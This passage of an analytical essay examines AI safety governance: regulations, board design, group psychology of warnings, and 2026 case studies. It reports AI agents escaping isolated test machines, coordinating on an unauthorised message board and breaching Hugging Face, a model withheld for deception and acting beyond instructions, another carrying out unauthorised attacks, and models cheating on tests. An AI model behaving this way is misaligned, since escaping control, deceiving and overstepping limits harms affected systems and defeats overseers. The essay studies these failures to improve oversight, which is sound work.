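Several laws and agreements now give someone a duty to manage these risks, but few of them attach it to an individual.

| Rule | Main duty | What it asks of individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety chapter | Companies that sign must divide up responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking severe risks | Executives in particular roles take on particular duties |
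| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | No named person |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | The bill that legislators passed in 2025 required designated senior staff, but the state then rewrote it along California's lines |
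| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers must have annual independent audits from 2028 | The new duty falls on an outside auditor |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies voluntarily accept outside assessment and oversight by an independent board committee | The duties fall on teams and committees |

The EU code is the most detailed. A company can satisfy it by giving oversight to a board committee and making the executives who run research or products responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who doesn't run the business that produces those risks, must monitor them, and internal auditors check the whole arrangement. This is closer to Britain's regime for senior bankers than any of the American rules are, although the code is voluntary and doesn't make the executives personally liable.

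OpenAI's public response to the code, the Frontier Governance Framework, is vaguer and names no individual. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in California and its Irish subsidiary responsible in the EU, where the subsidiary's board oversees the risks. The document is only a summary of a fuller framework, which may name people.

SB 53 includes one useful protection against warnings failing to reach the people in charge. Large developers must give certain staff an anonymous way to report dangers and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This guards against a failure like the one before the Challenger launch, when engineers' objections never reached NASA's top managers. But quarterly reports could arrive too late if a release is only days away.

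The same law can penalise a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's 2026 framework a watered-down version of the 2025 one. For instance, the newer framework doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says the older framework remains in use and goes beyond what the law requires. Both claims can be true, and promises that appear only in the older framework may be harder to enforce.

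Companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Writing the next month in *The AI control gap*, Vellante (2026) considers it a good start but objects that it creates no public authority with guaranteed access or penalties. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, the first deadline under the accord. If an auditor found a serious problem, the company would still decide what to do about it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are also planning their own standards body without government oversight.

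### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Even a body that takes a clear position may not be able to maintain it. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Four of the six directors supported the decision; the other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

Unlike the reviewers, the four OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman knew one another's views, had a majority, and had full authority over the company under the nonprofit's rules. Investors had no vote. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. One of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the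 decision. Altman returned within days, and three of the four left the board.

Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, so the episode is poor evidence about how a board would judge a dangerous model. It is better evidence about the limits of a board's power, because the directors could fire the chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. They also gave the staff very little explanation, so even employees who might have sympathised had little reason to side with them. A fuller explanation might have won the board some support, but perhaps not enough with so much money at stake.

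OpenAI has since strengthened the legal position of its overseers. The nonprofit can appoint and remove every director of the company. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit's directors must act in support of its mission. The company's directors must put that mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety. Employees can still leave, and investors can still apply pressure.

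### Competition and ownership

Some people conclude that competition and ownership matter more than group psychology. They think a company racing its rivals will bypass any committee, and that overseers who benefit from the company's growth will take its risks less seriously. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

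Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board, and he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano, who is also on the committee, wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

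The companies' policies allow for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its earlier pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell short, arguing that a pause by one company could do little good while others carried on. Anthropic made that choice openly, and it doesn't appear to have resulted from committee members being afraid to speak up.

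Group psychology mostly helps explain whether people notice and mention a danger, while ownership and competition mostly help explain what happens after someone gives a warning. Clearer warnings do little good if a company ignores its advisers. But Kolter's two requests for a delay suggest that some warnings do get results, at least when acting on them means a delay and not the loss of the chief executive's job.

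### Proposals for stronger boards

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier set out options for a board that could review releases. Many of their points concern procedure. They warn that a board may be unable to act if its decisions require too large a majority or too many members present, which "could bias the board towards inaction".

The way a board counts its majority can affect whether it stops a release. Suppose three of its ten members miss a meeting. If stopping the release takes a majority of those present, four of the remaining seven can do it. If it takes a majority of all members, six of the seven must agree, so each absence has the same effect as a vote for the release. When the default is to hold a model back, requiring a majority of all members makes a release harder.

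Schuett and colleagues also recommend barring a company from removing board members over the substance of their decisions, and they think a board is more independent if it chooses its own future members. By contrast, OpenAI's leadership chooses the members of its advisory group every year. A contract could make an outside board's decisions binding, perhaps by letting the company's directors override a decision only with a majority at least as large as the board's. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to resist giving up that much power.

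Their main example of a binding board is Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Its members may abstain on other matters but not when they deliberate on a case, which is close to a rule requiring a stated position. Meta funds the board through a trust, which gives the board some distance from the company. But a wrong decision about one post is usually easy to reverse and affects far fewer people than the release of a dangerous model, so Meta gave up less by accepting a binding board than an AI developer would.

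A board without binding powers can still make its advice harder to ignore. The Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee at ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had no binding powers, but its members could publicly criticise the organisation's decisions. An AI company could give its reviewers the same right, with limits to keep dangerous technical details secret. That might help reviewers who think objecting is pointless, though those who are afraid to object would need even more courage to do it in public.

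Schuett and colleagues point out that teams may also assess risks less thoroughly if they expect a new board to do it. Suppose a company's safety team catches 80% of dangerous releases, and a new board catches half of those the team misses, so that together they catch 90%. If the team then becomes less careful and catches only 60%, the total falls to 80%, the same as the team caught without the board.

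## Warnings and decisions at AI companies in 2026

In 2026 some safety decisions at AI companies became public in enough detail to compare with the research. The accounts cover only decisions that made the news, and most come from people who were involved and have reasons to defend themselves.

### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) adds the decision of 27 June from the technical report.

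| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Not clear |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents using the message board | Judged that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Security staff dealt with an outage that agents had caused the day before | Repaired the system and let testing resume |
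| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | Investigated and began stopping tests |

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, date the breach to 11 July, about six weeks after the first sign and eight days before the last alert.

The clearest failure was that information did not reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had traced an alert to it eight days before the incident. Similarly, the officials who launched Challenger lacked a vital fact.

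Warning signs can look harmless one at a time. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agents are breaking out, and that each of three independent signs is five times as likely to appear if they are as if they aren't. Someone who sees one sign should put the chance at about 5%, while someone who sees all three should put it at about 56%. If three teams each saw one sign, each could reasonably continue even though the company as a whole had good reason to stop.

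The decision on 27 June needs a different explanation, because the on-call staff did know about the message board. They may simply have misjudged it. They were testing how well models could hack, so some suspicious activity was to be expected, and models had been cheating on tests in smaller ways for years. According to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta said within weeks that their own models had also hacked real systems during tests, so OpenAI was not the only company whose precautions fell short.

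Security staff also see many false alarms. Suppose ignoring a real breakout does 200 times as much damage as pausing a harmless test. Staff should then pause whenever more than one in 201 such alerts is real. If they had seen 50 similar alerts and only one was real, they should have paused every time, even though 49 of those pauses would have been unnecessary. If they had seen 5,000 and only one was real, carrying on was reasonable. OpenAI doesn't say in its August account how many they had seen, so we can't tell whether the staff were careless or unlucky.

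The default probably mattered too, because the test would continue unless somebody stopped it. After the outage, the company resumed testing once it had made repairs. OpenAI has since changed this default for the most severe alerts, and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

The new rule might have changed the decision of 27 June. The on-call staff had traced the alert to something real, so they could hardly have called it a false positive. But the rule would have applied only if someone had rated the alert among the most severe, and people who thought the test could safely continue might not have.

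There is less evidence for diffusion of responsibility. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test, so the old rules presumably left some doubt. But it isn't clear from the public accounts whether the team in May reported what it saw or assumed that somebody else would. Commercial pressure seems an even weaker explanation. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so stopping its test would probably not have delayed a product.

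OpenAI concedes in its August account that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which amounts to admitting a mistake. In the technical report, as Sabin quotes it, the company wrote "could have" and so admitted only that another response was possible.

Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claim that its monitoring software, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company based the claim on its current system, and it had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. A system without those changes might have done worse.

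Outsiders have not been able to establish who knew what. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Jackson and Ford report that the researchers had six days and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first sign, in May. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might be using other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company. Messages from the staff on duty, if investigators obtain them, would be better evidence than anything public so far.

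### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later OpenAI acted on a warning. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in tests the model had been more deceptive than the company would accept and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company's own researchers had voiced concerns.

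It isn't clear who made the decision. Jain explained it to the press, but the press accounts don't cover the roles of Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the board-level committee, or whether anyone disagreed, so we can't learn from this case which of these safeguards works.

The decision was easier than the one on 27 June for two reasons. The evidence came from tests of the model awaiting release, so the people deciding did not have to piece it together from several teams. The release also needed approval, so a doubtful executive could hold the model back by withholding it, whereas the on-call staff had to interrupt something already under way.

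Fear of blame may have contributed to the delay. After the breach, OpenAI could expect far more criticism for releasing a model that misbehaved than for delaying one. State officials were investigating, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. The company had also paused some of its training in August, so another delay was a smaller change of plan. The safety concerns may still have been sincere.

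OpenAI had commercial reasons both for and against scrapping Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the company lost a new model just before its annual developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He expects people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. But he points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI also gave up less than it first appears, because it planned to build later versions from the same base model.

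A single refusal doesn't show that OpenAI has a reliable process. The company had recently released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, after acknowledging, according to Senator Blumenthal's office, that the model would be harder to monitor. On the day of the GPT-6.1 announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. It would help to know how both models scored on the same tests, and whether OpenAI set its standard before it saw the results.

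Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should make it. He argues that companies gain financially from having the best model on the market, and that a cautious company can't stop its competitors from being reckless. He also notes that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to contain its models and to disclose incidents promptly. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

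His argument is much stronger for approvals than for refusals. Hardly anyone thinks a company should have to release a model it considers unsafe, so OpenAI needed no outside permission to hold this one back. The danger is that the same people could have approved it, perhaps without anyone outside the company seeing the test results. A government reviewer would still depend on the company for many of the facts and could be too cautious or too slow, as the EPA has been with new chemicals, but it would not lose customers by refusing a release.

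### Letters and resignations

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

A letter like this can reduce pluralistic ignorance. An OpenAI employee who thought she was almost alone in worrying about the pace of development could now see that hundreds of colleagues shared her view. But unlike a rule that requires everyone to state a position, a letter doesn't reveal why the others stayed silent. They may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never got round to it.

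Signing is also easier than objecting at work. The signatories called on governments to act, and none of them had to tell a colleague that a particular model was unsafe. As the list grows, people may sign to fit in. Most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in 2023 to bring Altman back, and some of them may also have signed to fit in.

Nobody can say how many signatories held the same view before July. Some may have hidden earlier doubts, while others may have become worried only when they heard about the breach. An anonymous survey from the spring would have helped distinguish the two groups.

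The letter's effect is also unclear. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The letter may have made it easier for them to promise this, but the breach explains the promises at least as well.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

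A resignation is more convincing than a signature because someone who gives up a good job over a concern is probably sincere. But a resignation also removes a dissenter. If one of the four doubters resigned before the Friday vote, the remaining reviewers would split three to three, and the company would release the model if its default were to proceed. If the company replaced her with someone who had no doubts, the vote would be four to three for release. The remaining doubters might also find it harder to object, as Asch's participants did after an ally left the room.

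Resignations are poor evidence of how common doubts are. Safety staff also leave for ordinary reasons or because the company has reorganised their work. The Next Web lists three OpenAI safety teams that closed between May 2024 and February 2026. To judge whether the autumn departures were unusual, one would need to know how many safety staff left in a normal year and what they said privately when they left.

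### The dismissals at OpenAI

At about the same time, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety employees who wrote to its oversight bodies on 8 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

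The three gave their own accounts. Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the company's IT staff had not removed her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed.

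A central question is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Both could be partly right if the general rule about confidential information was clear but employees could not tell from it what they were allowed to share with outside investigators. The wording of the policies in September and a record of what each person had shared would largely settle the question.

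OpenAI also had motives other than silencing critics. A news article in September had revealed details of its newest model's design, and any company would want to stop leaks that could help competitors. The three deny being the article's source. Even if every dismissal was justified, employees who don't know the reasons may avoid anything they think could have led to one, including legitimate contact with METR. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for explaining so little.

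The letter also contains evidence in the company's favour. Its writers say that until the dismissals they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, which fits the reports that researchers' concerns led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Comparing the number of concerns staff raised before and after the dismissals would help show whether this changed in October. A fall could mean that staff had become afraid to raise concerns, or that the company had fixed some of the problems.

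They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set out how staff may work with outside organisations. The last request would be the easiest to meet. With written rules, staff would know what they could say, and the company could cite the rules if somebody broke them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the argument as eight numbered claims, most of them graded with words such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely". Readers can therefore dispute one of the steps and still accept the conclusion. But such words can be as vague as the "fair" chance that the Joint Chiefs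 gave the Bay of Pigs plan.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic had concluded. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

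This is much more useful than a vote that the risk is low. Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities weakens with each more capable model, and might not last as long as reassurance based on good safeguards. If the seven reviewers had to give their answer, confidence and main reason in this form, a company could tell which approvals to revisit before the next release.

METR described the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. That is reassuring about this review, but readers might not learn about a review that a company had blocked.

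The review came out on 20 October and concerned the risk in July, so it could not delay the release of those models. METR's reviewers therefore faced less pressure than a panel that has to decide within days. They might have found it harder to be as candid if their answer could have prevented an Anthropic product launch.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published the month before the review, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties.

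The objection about authority is hard to answer because METR can only publish its view. The effect of the social ties is less certain. Friends may be reluctant to criticise one another, although members of close-knit student teams and company boards often spoke more freely than strangers. The harsh wording of the October review suggests that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic, but it still agreed that the risk was low. A review that reached the opposite conclusion would be a better test of METR's independence.

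In November METR published two further assessments after seeing much more of Anthropic's private data. They covered a different risk, that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

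More access made the reasons for METR's conclusions harder to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to take much of METR's judgement on trust, like a committee member who speaks late and has heard a colleague's verdict without the reasons.
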